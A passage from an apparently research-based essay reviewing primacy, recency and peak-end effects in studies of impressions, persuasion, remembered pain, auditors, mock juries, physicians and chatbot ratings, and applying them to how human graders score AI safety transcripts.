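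An experiment with a yes-or-no response comes closer to a pass-or-fail verdict. In *Sequential effects in impression formation with binary intermittent responding* (1969), 100 undergraduates saw three favourable and three unfavourable traits in all 20 possible orders. After each trait, they said whether they liked or disliked the person. Later traits had more influence, and unfavourable traits tended to carry more weight than favourable ones. A grader who judged after every exchange whether a transcript was still safe would be doing much the same task.

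Unlike people who are told someone's traits, graders have to draw their own conclusions from behaviour. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports a preregistered study in which 1,395 people judged videos of 200 others, each filmed in ten situations. The researchers expected primacy but did not find it. Instead, judgements of the later situations agreed more closely with the overall impression, which they call an acquaintance effect. This is not clear evidence of recency, because a viewer's judgement of the tenth situation may draw on what they learned from the first nine. It would then match the overall impression even if the viewer gave the tenth situation no extra weight.

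In *Content and Order in the Formation of Impressions*, Mink and Briggs (1965) took two contrasting descriptions of a character from each of three short stories and gave them to readers in either order. Some passages dominated the final judgement regardless of order or whether the reader had also given a rating halfway through. A primacy effect appeared only when neither passage dominated and readers rated the character once, at the end. A severe violation in a transcript may similarly dominate a grader's judgement wherever it appears, with order mattering more for milder violations.

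### Two opposing messages and the delays around them

Research on persuasion had equally mixed results. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, Carl Hovland and his colleagues examined message order in a 1957 book. Many studies found that the first of two messages had more influence, others found that the last did, and some found no difference. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could explain much of this disagreement.

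Miller and Campbell edited the record of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the material for the plaintiff formed one long block and all the material for the other side formed another, according to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*. People heard the blocks either back to back or a week apart, then gave their judgement either immediately or a week later.

Their explanation starts from the fact that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. They also assumed that a message interferes with an opposing one that follows it closely. As an invented example, suppose a message starts at a strength of 1.00, falls to 0.80 by the time a second message has ended, to 0.30 after a week and to 0.28 after two weeks. Interference lowers the starting strength to 0.80 for a message heard straight after an opposing one.

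| Gap between messages | Delay before judgement | Strength of first message | Strength of second message | Miller and Campbell's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.80 | 0.80 | no order effect |
| none | one week | 0.30 | 0.24 | primacy |
| one week | none | 0.30 | 1.00 | recency |
| one week | one week | 0.28 | 0.30 | no order effect |

Recency appears when most of the first message's fading is over and the second message's has not begun. If people hear the messages together and judge them a week later, both have faded by about the same proportion, so the first message's early advantage determines which has more influence. If a week separates the messages and another week passes before the judgment, both are on the flat part of the forgetting curve, where an extra week makes little difference.

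A grader who reads a transcript in one sitting and scores it immediately is in the condition that produced no order effect. A grader who reads half of a long agent record, finishes it days later and scores it right away is closer to the condition that produced recency. A grader who reads a whole batch and scores it from memory the following week might show primacy. These parallels are loose because graders can scroll back, and because good and bad conduct alternate in many transcripts, whereas each of Miller and Campbell's blocks presented one side at length.

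### Remembered pain and the peak-end rule

Under the peak-end rule, people rate a remembered experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1993 with short plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had a short version and one three times as long. Viewers rated their feelings continuously as they watched and gave an overall rating afterwards. A weighted average of the strongest rating and the last rating predicted the overall rating well, and the film's length did not independently predict it.

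Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds, then rated the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Their discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted both ratings. The length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect on how patients remembered it. In a later randomised trial, Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman had doctors leave the colonoscope in place briefly at the end of some procedures. This made the procedure longer but its final minutes milder, and those patients remembered it as less unpleasant.

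Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether a milder ending could lead people to choose more pain. In one trial, 32 male students put one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they put the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When the experimenter asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Half might have been expected to choose it if they couldn't tell the trials apart, and none if they wanted to minimise pain.

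The students' discomfort scores, on a scale from 0 to 14, fit the rule. At 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, and the long trial's average fell by 2.65 during the extra half minute. If the worst discomfort came at about 60 seconds, averaging the peak and the end gives 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.0 for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no improvement, six chose the short one. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

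The experiment clearly shows that people neglected duration. It is weaker evidence that the ending has extra weight, because the milder half minute also lowered the average discomfort of the long trial. A student who compared the unweighted averages of the two trials would also have preferred the long one.

The peak-end rule has also failed in some settings. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah, 2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule predicts that a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one will please people less than the very desirable gift alone, but no age group showed this effect.

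### Why a strong correlation with the end can mislead

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's overall ratings of it (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The beginning, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability had weaker effects, and duration had almost none. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), used 85 studies that reported a peak effect and 95 that reported an end effect, and found a correlation of 0.57.

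In both versions, however, the plain average of all the moments predicted the overall rating about as well as the peak and end did. This makes the correlation hard to interpret, because the end is part of the average and usually resembles the rest of the experience. For example, someone in constant pain has a bad ending and a bad average, so their overall rating will match both.

We can calculate how large a correlation would appear if the last item had no extra weight at all. Suppose a grader gives each of ten exchanges a weight of exactly one tenth, and the severities vary equally at every position. If the severities are unrelated, the grader's total correlates with the last exchange at the square root of one tenth, or 0.32. If any two exchanges in the same transcript correlate at ρ, the figure becomes

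√[(1 + 9ρ) / 10]

With ρ at 0.3 it is already 0.61, slightly above the figure in the meta-analysis. Exchanges in real transcripts probably correlate, because a chatbot that answers carelessly once is likely to do so again. A study of graders could therefore find a strong correlation between the last exchange and the verdict even if every grader weighted the exchanges equally.

To test whether the end has extra weight, researchers must include the average in the same statistical model. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, did this with four samples totalling 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. Participants reported how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks, producing 131,575 reports, and then gave overall ratings. The last report correlated at 0.63 with a person's average report, and the average correlated at 0.68 with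 agreement that "In general, I feel happy". If the last report had no influence beyond the average, it should correlate with that answer at about 0.63 × 0.68, or 0.43. It actually correlated at 0.51, so the average accounts for most of the apparent end effect.

The next table gives the weights of the average, the happiest report and the last report in a model that included all three. Each weight is the number of standard deviations the answer changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

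| Question after four weeks | Average | Happiest report | Last report | Extra variance explained by happiest and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 2.4 points |
| Happy over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.10 | 0.7 points |
| Average response to the daily question | 0.67 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.2 points |

The average mattered far more than the happiest or last report in every case. When Scharbert and colleagues asked people for their average response, neither the happiest nor the last report had a detectable effect. The comparison between wordings is only suggestive, since just 374 people answered that question and the confidence interval for the last report's weight ran from −0.04 to 0.13. Scharbert and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

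Longer periods had stronger effects. In answers about the past four weeks, the last week had a weight of 0.20. In answers about the average response, the happiest day had a weight of 0.15 and the happiest week 0.21, but the last day and last week still had no significant effect. The stronger effects may partly be a statistical artefact, because a single week can supply 35 of the 140 reports in a person's average. Across all the questions and periods, 10 of the 18 peak and end effects were significant.

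The findings for unpleasant feelings are more relevant to safety grading than those for happiness. In additional analyses, the peak affected people's overall ratings of anxiety more than the end did, and the end had no effect on their ratings of stress. Scharbert and colleagues warn that the same pattern may not hold for every kind of judgement. They also point out that using the peak and end may be reasonable, because a recent report can show where someone's life is heading. Similarly, if a chatbot's conduct has been improving, its latest behaviour could help a grader judge what it will do next.

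### From remembered experiences to graded transcripts

The peak-end pattern also appears in people who only observe an experience, which is closer to a grader's position when reading a transcript. The doctor and nurse at each colonoscopy rated the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that these judgements mostly followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the length of the procedure.

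A 1992 experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman was even more like grading. They showed people a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly recorded every five minutes by someone exposed to something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. The readers then judged the whole episode. The worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and duration accounted for only another 3%.

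Readers considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort to the same series. Adding the 4 lowers the plain average only from 5 to 4.75, but lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 6. The large difference in readers' judgements therefore favours the peak-end rule over simple averaging, whereas the cold-water choices could not distinguish between them. Forgetting is also an unlikely cause, since three or four numbers are easy to remember. If graders summarise transcripts in this way, letting them reread the earlier exchanges might not remove the recency effect.

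The bigger difference is that graders usually have a criterion. Varey and Kahneman's readers had to decide how bad an episode was overall, without a rule for combining its moments. A grader applying an any-violation rule can check each exchange against a written standard and does not have to combine them. Scharbert and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the last report mattered least when the question named the quantity people had to estimate. A form that asks whether the system was "safe overall" is more like the question about happiness in general, so the ending probably influences the answer more.

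The peak half of the rule limits how far the ending can decide a verdict. Let p be the weight on the worst exchange and 1 − p the weight on the last one, so that

score = p × worst severity + (1 − p) × last severity

and the grader fails the transcript if the score reaches the threshold θ. In the original warfarin transcript the worst severity is 1 and the last is 0, so the score is p. In the mirror version both are 1, so the score is 1. With equal weights the scores are 0.5 and 1.0, and any grader with a threshold of 0.5 or lower fails both versions. The ending can rescue a severe violation only when θ is greater than p, which requires a lenient grader or one who pays little attention to the worst exchange.

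This grader would also give the same score to a conversation with one severe violation and a conversation with nine, as long as both ended safely. That would be a serious mistake under an averaging rule but is harmless under an any-violation rule, where only the weight on the ending can cause a wrong score.

The peak-end rule predicts that order will change more verdicts on borderline transcripts than on flagrant ones. Suppose p is 0.5, θ is 0.4 and the worst exchange has a severity of 0.6. The transcript scores 0.3 and passes if that exchange comes early and the conversation ends safely, but it scores 0.6 and fails if the exchange comes last. With a severity of 1, it would fail in either case. Mink and Briggs similarly found order effects only where no passage dominated.

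These calculations assume that the grader recognises the worst exchange when reading it. A grader who misses the danger in the ibuprofen advice will register no peak and will pass the original transcript however large p is.

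## Experiments in which people read evidence and gave a verdict

Like graders, auditors, jurors and doctors read conflicting evidence and reach a conclusion. Since the 1930s, researchers have given people in these roles, or people acting them out, the same evidence in different orders, so any difference in their conclusions should come from the order. Later evidence usually had more influence, but in some experiments the order made no detectable difference, and in a few, the earlier evidence had more influence.

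### Auditors judging a company

Auditors gather evidence about a company piece by piece, and some of it usually conflicts. *Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing* (Ashton and Ashton, 1988) reported five experiments in simplified auditing settings. How far participants changed their minds depended on the order of the evidence and on how the researchers presented it. Participants also reacted more strongly to evidence against their current belief than to evidence for it. In the belief-adjustment model, this stronger reaction causes recency.

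*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments in which 251 experienced auditors read more detailed audit cases. The evidence was all positive in the first experiment and all negative in the second, and order had no significant effect in either. In the third, the auditors read two conflicting items. Those who gave an opinion after each item showed recency, but those who gave a single opinion at the end did not. In the fourth, with four mixed items, both groups showed recency.

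One explanation is that auditors can weigh two items together but start updating as they read when there are four. The belief-adjustment model suggests another, which is that some auditors always update as they read, and the effect may have been too small to detect with two items but large enough with four. With the settings used earlier (a starting belief of 0.5, full sensitivity and items worth +0.6 or −0.6), reversing the order of one good and one bad item changes the final belief by 0.36. Two good items followed by two bad ones leave the belief at 0.15, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.85, a difference of about 0.7.

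Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, analysed the judgements of 253 auditors working in Germany for one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read a struggling company's financial statements, adapted from a real audit, and estimated how likely the company was to stay in business for another year. They then received more evidence, with the good news either first or last.

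In the first experiment, 161 auditors read four items and gave a new estimate after each. On average, their estimates rose by 8.4 percentage points when the good news came last and fell by 4.0 points when the bad news came last, a gap of 12.4 points. In the second, 92 auditors received eight longer items together and gave one estimate at the end. The gap was 11.7 points.

Koch and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure how critically the auditors examine evidence. The step-by-step results for the half who scored lower show where the recency effect came from.

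| Evidence | Change in estimate when it came first | Change in estimate when it came last | Extra effect of coming last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good items | +21.6 | +30.3 | 8.7 |
| Two bad items | −19.2 | −27.0 | 7.8 |

The extra effects add up to this group's recency effect of 16.5 points. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the auditors gave a new estimate immediately after every item. The same evidence had more effect when it contradicted what the auditors had just read, as the belief-adjustment model predicts. In the half who scored higher on this kind of scepticism, the recency effect was 7.6 points, but the evidence that such scepticism reduces recency was only marginally significant.

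Order can change auditors' decisions as well as their estimates. In *Are Spanish auditors skeptical in going concern evaluations?* (Guiral and Esteo, 2006), auditors who read the favourable evidence last were more confident that the client would survive and issued less severe reports. *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment* (Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, 1990) reports that order also affected how reasonable tax professionals considered an ambiguous tax treatment and what they recommended to the client.

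Findings are mixed on whether experience reduces recency. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found less recency among more experienced auditors, but Guiral and Esteo found no such benefit, and neither did Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*. In the first experiment by Koch and colleagues, general audit experience made no difference, but auditors who knew the client's industry showed less recency. That benefit did not reappear in the second experiment. If industry knowledge does help, a physician who grades medical conversations might be less susceptible than a veteran grader with no medical training.

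### One verdict or a running verdict

Qiao and Lagnado compared the two response modes using a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Participants recruited online read a factual summary, then four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some read the prosecution's set first, and others read the defence's first. In Study 1, 81 of the 159 participants gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every piece. The other 78 did so only after each set of four.

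The step-by-step judges put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution came last and at 0.48 when the defence did. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. In the other group, order had no significant effect on the probability or the verdict. The effect of order differed significantly between the two groups.

The second group gave an opinion halfway through as well as at the end, so its task was not a pure end-of-sequence judgement. Qiao and Lagnado knew that the halfway opinion could produce recency if people treated each set as one large item, but no recency appeared.

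In Study 2, 93 participants judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. Their final ratings averaged 0.61 when the prosecution came last and 0.55 when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. Their verdicts did not depend on order either. Qiao and Lagnado concluded that the recency effect in Study 1 came from judging the last set piece by piece, and that coming last was not enough to cause it.

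The results support this conclusion less firmly than they may appear to. The gap in Study 2 was in the direction of recency, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 15 points. That interval excludes the 19-point gap among the step-by-step judges in Study 1 but includes the auditors' 11.7-point gap.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. Bayes' rule combines these answers with a person's previous rating to give the rating they should reach next. The step-by-step judges came close to that rating at every stage. This is surprising, because Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in any order when the strength of each item is fixed. Perhaps people considered the same evidence stronger when it came later. Small departures from the rule could also have built up over eight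 judgements.

In Study 2, people departed further from Bayes' rule when they judged the second set as a whole.

| Side that came last | Average final rating | Rating implied by participants' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Defence | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Participants' answers to the probability questions implied that the side presented first should have had a 21-point advantage. But participants moved further towards the side presented last than those answers implied, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. The difference between the actual and implied ratings was statistically significant only when the defence came last. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people found it hard to answer the probability questions about four pieces of evidence at once, in which case the implied ratings may not mean much. Still, the lack of an overall order effect does not prove that participants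 weighed early and late evidence equally.

### Recency and primacy in other mock trials

German law gives the defendant the last word in a criminal trial, whereas in US federal courts the prosecution may reply to the defence's closing argument. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested whether this difference could affect the verdict. Their mock jurors read about an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. They saw each piece of evidence only once and gave one final verdict. Half of them also said midway which verdict they leaned towards.

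In the first study, with 221 people, participants thought guilt less likely when the evidence favouring the defendant came last than when favourable and incriminating evidence were mixed throughout, but the effect on verdicts was not significant. The second study, with 332 people, added a condition in which the incriminating evidence came last, and this time order also affected verdicts. Among people who had not given a midway opinion, recency was considerable for a single judgement at the end. About 28% of them convicted when the favourable evidence came last, 41% when the evidence was mixed and 55% when the incriminating evidence came last.

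Giving a midway opinion did not significantly change the size of the effect, so the halfway rating in Qiao and Lagnado's study probably doesn't explain why they found no effect. According to Engel and colleagues' statistical model of the second study, the midway opinions show how far people changed their minds.

| Evidence in the first half | Leaned towards guilty midway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
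| Against the defendant | 61% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| In the defendant's favour | 12% | 58% |

Engel and colleagues describe this as people correcting for the bias in what they saw first, but a successful correction would have brought the three groups together. Instead, the later evidence reversed their order, and the group that had leaned least towards conviction ended up convicting most often.

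Older experiments produced both effects. In 1938, Weld and Roff read out eleven witness statements from a real trial and found recency whichever side's witnesses came last. Norman Anderson found it in 1959 among people who gave successive judgements on prosecution and defence evidence, and Adrian Furnham replicated the result in 1986. But Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier experiments had not followed courtroom procedure closely enough. In his simulated trials, the most guilty verdicts came when the strongest prosecution witnesses appeared first. (This is D. C. Pennington, not the Nancy Pennington who helped develop the story model.)

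Enescu and Kuhn (2012) report that even Pennington's primacy effect became a recency effect when an overnight recess separated the two sides' cases. The reversal fits Miller and Campbell's account, in which people have largely forgotten the first message by the time they hear the second.

Engel and his co-authors moved whole blocks of evidence, whereas other researchers moved one item. Costabile and Klein (2005) placed the same incriminating evidence with either the first or the last witness, and mock jurors convicted more often when it came last. The jurors tended to choose the verdict that matched the evidence they remembered best, so memory seems to have mattered more here than in the auditors' step-by-step judgements. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports similar experiments with four or six pieces of evidence. More people convicted when the last piece was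 strong than when it was weak, and there was no sign of primacy.

Enescu and Kuhn sent a 20-minute film of a mock trial over a road accident to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland and asked them to watch it once and then give a verdict. The film had six versions, which differed only in the order of three witnesses. Among the 208 judges who replied, significantly fewer convicted when an eyewitness for the defence testified last. This witness was a stranger to the defendant and had seen a car of a different colour. Judges' ratings of how strongly each witness's evidence pointed towards guilt or innocence did not explain the effect of order.

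All six versions ended with the defendant repeating his alibi, so the witness who mattered was the last of the three but spoke before the defendant. Similarly, when a transcript ends with thanks and a goodbye, the last substantial exchange may influence a grader. However, only 11% of the invited judges responded, so those who took part may not have been typical.

### Doctors making a diagnosis

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, asked family physicians about a patient who had a brief neurological disturbance, a normal brain scan and a history of lung cancer. The two possible diagnoses were a brain tumour and a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. The physicians considered a TIA less likely when they read about the lung cancer at the end of the case than at the start. This happened whether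 they gave one estimate or several, and among both more and less experienced physicians.

Chapman and colleagues say this contradicts the belief-adjustment model, which they take to predict primacy when people give a single judgement at the end. But that prediction applies to simple tasks, and the model predicts recency if the case counts as complex.

*Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998) describes a larger experiment, with usable answers from 315 family physicians. They read about a young woman with pain on urinating, whose history and physical examination suggested a urinary tract infection but whose laboratory results did not. After each piece of information, they estimated the probability of an infection. Both groups started at about 67%, but those who saw the laboratory results last finished at 50.9%, and those who saw the history and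 examination last finished at 59.1%.

Judging by their estimates, the physicians treated the history and examination as stronger evidence when they came last. This supports the same explanation for Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step judges, whose ratings also suggested that how strong an item seemed depended on its position. If safety graders do the same, asking them to score the severity of each exchange before combining the scores may not remove the order effect, because the severity scores could already reflect it.

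Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues, in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy* (2022), found that the order of information affected the accuracy of initial diagnoses but not final ones. They gave 52 trainee cardiologists in the Netherlands twelve ambiguous cases of chest pain. Some saw the patient's electrocardiogram first, and the others saw the history first. On a scale from 0 to 1, initial accuracy was 0.49 for the electrocardiogram-first group and 0.73 for the history-first group. Once both groups had all the information, accuracy was 0.74 and 0.75, respectively.

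This is good evidence that a poor start need not lead to a worse final diagnosis. It is weaker evidence that order had no effect, since two groups can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Also, the history helps in interpreting the electrocardiogram and vice versa, and the two need not support different diagnoses.

Doctors can also favour early information. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer studied how physicians distort new information to fit the diagnosis they already favour. The other medical experiments found recency effects, so if this tendency was present in them, it was weaker than the effect of the later information.

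### Why the results disagree

The number of judgements explains part of the disagreement. Step-by-step judgement produced recency among the auditors, Qiao and Lagnado's participants, and the physicians in both medical experiments that used it. But according to Engel and colleagues, Stone found clear primacy in 1969 even though his mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side's case.

Single judgements at the end gave less consistent results.

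| Experiment | People judging | Evidence | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubbs and colleagues, third experiment | auditors | 2 items | none detected |
| Tubbs and colleagues, fourth experiment | auditors | 4 items | recency |
| Koch and colleagues, second experiment | auditors | 8 long items | recency |
| Qiao and Lagnado, Study 1 | online participants | 8 items in two sets | none detected |
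| Engel and colleagues, second study | mock jurors | about a dozen items | recency |
| Enescu and Kuhn | Swiss judges | 3 witnesses on film | recency for one witness |
| Chapman and colleagues | family physicians | one written case | recency |

The amount of information accounts for some of these differences. Jane Kennedy also gave auditors eight items in 1993 and asked for one judgement, but found no recency. Her items averaged 13 words, and the auditors had no background material to read. Koch and colleagues' items averaged 73 words and came on top of a full set of financial statements. They argue that this made it harder for auditors to consider everything together, so more of them updated their opinion as they read. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their task may have been too easy to have this effect. Koch and colleagues had predicted that more and longer items would produce recency and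 chose their items accordingly, whereas Qiao and Lagnado offered their explanation after seeing their results. Neither study varied item length while keeping everything else the same.

In a 1998 comparison by Kerstholt and Jackson, mock jurors showed recency when they judged guilt after every piece of evidence. Those who judged once at the end showed it only if they had received background information. This is consistent with the auditors' results, but Qiao and Lagnado's participants read a case summary and still showed no detectable order effect when they judged once at the end.

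The strength of the conflict also matters. Order had no significant effect when all the evidence pointed the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* found that the recency effect increased as the conflicting items became further apart. The 2021 jury experiments found recency when the final item was strong. Among the Swiss judges, only one of the three witnesses produced a significant effect. Moving a weak item may have an effect too small to detect.

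Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their end-of-set judges built a story, which would make order less important. But people can build a coherent story and still give more weight to what they read last. Engel and colleagues asked participants to rate kinds of evidence before they knew about the case and again after the verdict. The ratings moved towards the chosen verdict by 4 or 5% of the scale, as one would expect if people were fitting the evidence into a consistent story. This shift was about the same whatever order the evidence came in, even though the order affected estimates of guilt. Perhaps the late evidence helped determine which story people settled on.

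The verdict may shift graders' scores in the same way if they score each exchange only after deciding whether the transcript passes. A researcher who then used those scores to predict the verdict would be partly predicting the verdict from itself.

### From courtrooms to transcripts

Lawyers can present the same facts in either order without changing the alleged crime, but the order of exchanges in a transcript is part of what happened. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and later withdraws it, reversing the two exchanges leaves the user with the dangerous advice. Under some verdict rules, the grader should react to that difference. The courtroom results therefore apply most directly to exchanges whose order doesn't affect their meaning, such as an unsafe answer about medication and an unrelated answer about office chairs.

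Jurors also differ from graders who apply an any-violation rule, because jurors have to infer a fact they can't observe. They are right to weigh evidence on both sides, since a strong alibi can make an eyewitness's account less believable. The grader can see the violation in the transcript, so weighing good conduct against it would be a mistake. In the warfarin example, the referral to a doctor in exchange 10 casts no doubt on whether the chatbot recommended ibuprofen in exchange 4. The auditors' task is closer to judging whether a system is safe overall, because they were using mixed signs to predict a company's future.

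Many of these experiments are also weak evidence about the effect of the last exchange alone. In Qiao and Lagnado's studies, the evidence that came last was half of all the evidence, and in Koch and colleagues' second experiment it was a block of several long items. Costabile and Klein, the 2021 jury experiments and the Swiss film study are more relevant because they moved individual items. But the last item was still one of only a few, while the last reply in a ten-exchange transcript is a much smaller share of what the grader reads.

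Presenting all the evidence for one side before the other may make the recency effect look larger than it would be in a typical transcript. In the belief-adjustment example with two good and two bad items, reversing the order of the blocks changed the final belief by 0.71. If good and bad items alternate, the final belief changes by only 0.42 depending on which kind comes first. Graders should therefore show more recency when a chatbot behaves well for five exchanges and badly for the next five than when its good and bad replies are mixed together.

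A sizeable change in belief can change few verdicts if the average belief is far from the pass mark. In the auditors' step-by-step experiment, the final estimates had a standard deviation of about 20 points, and the order effect was 12.4 points. Suppose graders' beliefs about a transcript are normally distributed with the same spread, and their average would be exactly at the pass mark without an order effect. If half the effect raises the average in one order and half lowers it in the other, about 62% of graders would pass the transcript in the first order and 38% in the second. If the average started 40 points below the pass mark, the shares would be about 5% and 1%.

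Nothing in these experiments suggests that people consider only the last evidence they read. When Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step judges saw the defence evidence last, they still put the probability of guilt at 0.48. One would expect a rating near zero if they had ignored everything before that strong defence evidence.

Being able to reread the text may also reduce recency less than expected. Engel and colleagues prevented participants from returning to earlier evidence, and the Swiss judges were told to watch the film only once, so the recency in both groups could partly reflect poor memory. But the auditors in Koch and colleagues' second experiment received all eight items together, much as a grader receives a transcript, and the items at the end still influenced them more. Auditors who reported thinking harder about the case showed somewhat less recency, although this difference was only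 marginally significant.

None of the experiments in the table used more than about a dozen pieces of evidence. They therefore cannot show whether graders of a sixty-step agent record would give more weight to the ending, as most participants did, or to the beginning, as the belief-adjustment model predicts for a long series.

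## Ratings of human-AI conversations

Developers have long asked people to rate conversations with chatbots, usually for how enjoyable or useful they were. Some researchers also collect a score for each reply, and several of them found that later replies best predict the overall rating. But unlike experimenters working with witnesses and audit evidence, they rarely moved a good or bad reply to a different position, so a recency effect is only one possible explanation.

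### A regression from single replies to the whole

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of having paid online workers evaluate chatbots. In one, a worker played a character and chatted with one of four chatbots until each side had spoken six times. The worker marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, the worker rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on three similar questions.

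Smith and colleagues then tested which replies predicted the final rating:

1. They averaged the three marks for each reply. This gave six numbers per conversation, r₁ to r₆, each between 0 and 1.
2. They averaged the three final ratings into one overall score, Y.
3. They fitted the equation Y = b₀ + b₁r₁ + … + b₆r₆ + e, where e is the part of the overall score that the marks do not explain. The method, ordinary least squares, chooses the b values that make the sum of e² across all conversations as small as possible.
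4. They compared the coefficients b₁ to b₆.

If b₆ were 0.6, among conversations with the same marks for the first five replies, those whose last reply earned all three marks would score 0.6 points higher overall than those whose last reply earned none.

The coefficients were generally larger for later replies. Smith and colleagues call this a "possible recency bias" and suggest that workers may remember the latest replies better when they give the final rating. They are right to be cautious, because the same pattern could appear even if workers weighted all six replies equally.

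The coefficients for early replies are smaller partly because those replies gave workers less to judge. Every conversation began with the worker typing "Hi!", so the first replies were mostly greetings and small talk. A mark for a greeting probably reflects little of what the worker thought of the chatbot, and this noise shrinks the coefficient. If marks at different positions are unrelated, each coefficient is roughly the true weight multiplied by the share of the variation in marks at that position that reflects real differences. For example, if the true weight were 0.5 at every position and this share were 40% for early replies and 80% for late ones, the coefficients would be about 0.2 and 0.4.

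A worker's mark for a later reply may also reflect their opinion of earlier ones. Suppose a conversation has two replies, and the worker's overall score is the plain average of their true quality, 0.5q₁ + 0.5q₂. The worker marks the first reply at its true quality, so r₁ = q₁, but adds 40% of that quality to the mark for the second, so r₂ = q₂ + 0.4q₁. In terms of the marks, the overall score is then 0.3r₁ + 0.5r₂. The second reply appears to count for much more than the first, although the worker weighted them equally.

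Differences between the chatbots could have had a similar effect when Smith and colleagues pooled the data. The success rates they report for the preference question imply that the strongest and weakest chatbots were only about 3 percentage points apart on the first two replies (68% and 65%) but 21 points apart on the last four (71% and 50%). The later marks therefore also indicated which chatbot the worker had used. If workers disliked something about the weakest chatbot that the three marks did not capture, such as self-contradiction, some of that dislike would appear in the regression as an effect of the later replies.

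Ratings of other chatbots also show a gap that widens during a conversation. For *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), Lu, Jeuring and Gatt had 38 people rate replies in a simulated negotiation on a five-point scale. Ratings of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model's replies fell by 0.029 points per exchange relative to ratings of human-written replies, or about 0.6 points over the 23 exchanges.

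The sample was also small. Smith and colleagues had an average of 68 final ratings per chatbot, or about 270 in all. For a rough estimate of precision, assume that the overall scores typically differ from the regression's prediction by 0.8 points, and that the marks at each position have a standard deviation of 0.35 and are unrelated to the marks at other positions. Each coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.28 for a single chatbot and 0.14 for the pooled data. Two coefficients from the pooled data would have to differ by about 0.4 before the difference was clearly more than chance. That is a large difference, since six equal coefficients of 0.67 would be enough to raise the overall score from 1 to 5.

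Neighbouring replies tend to resemble each other, which makes the estimates even less precise. If any two marks in a conversation correlate at 0.5, the standard errors rise by about 30%. Smith and colleagues count each conversation once in their regression, so they avoid a more serious error that *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) describes, in which analysts treat every exchange as an independent observation and so overstate their evidence.

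The results may not apply to current systems or to safety graders. The largest of the four chatbots had 2.7 billion parameters, and the weakest often gave replies that made little sense in context. The workers also rated conversations they had just taken part in, whereas safety graders usually read other people's conversations.

### Participants and outside readers

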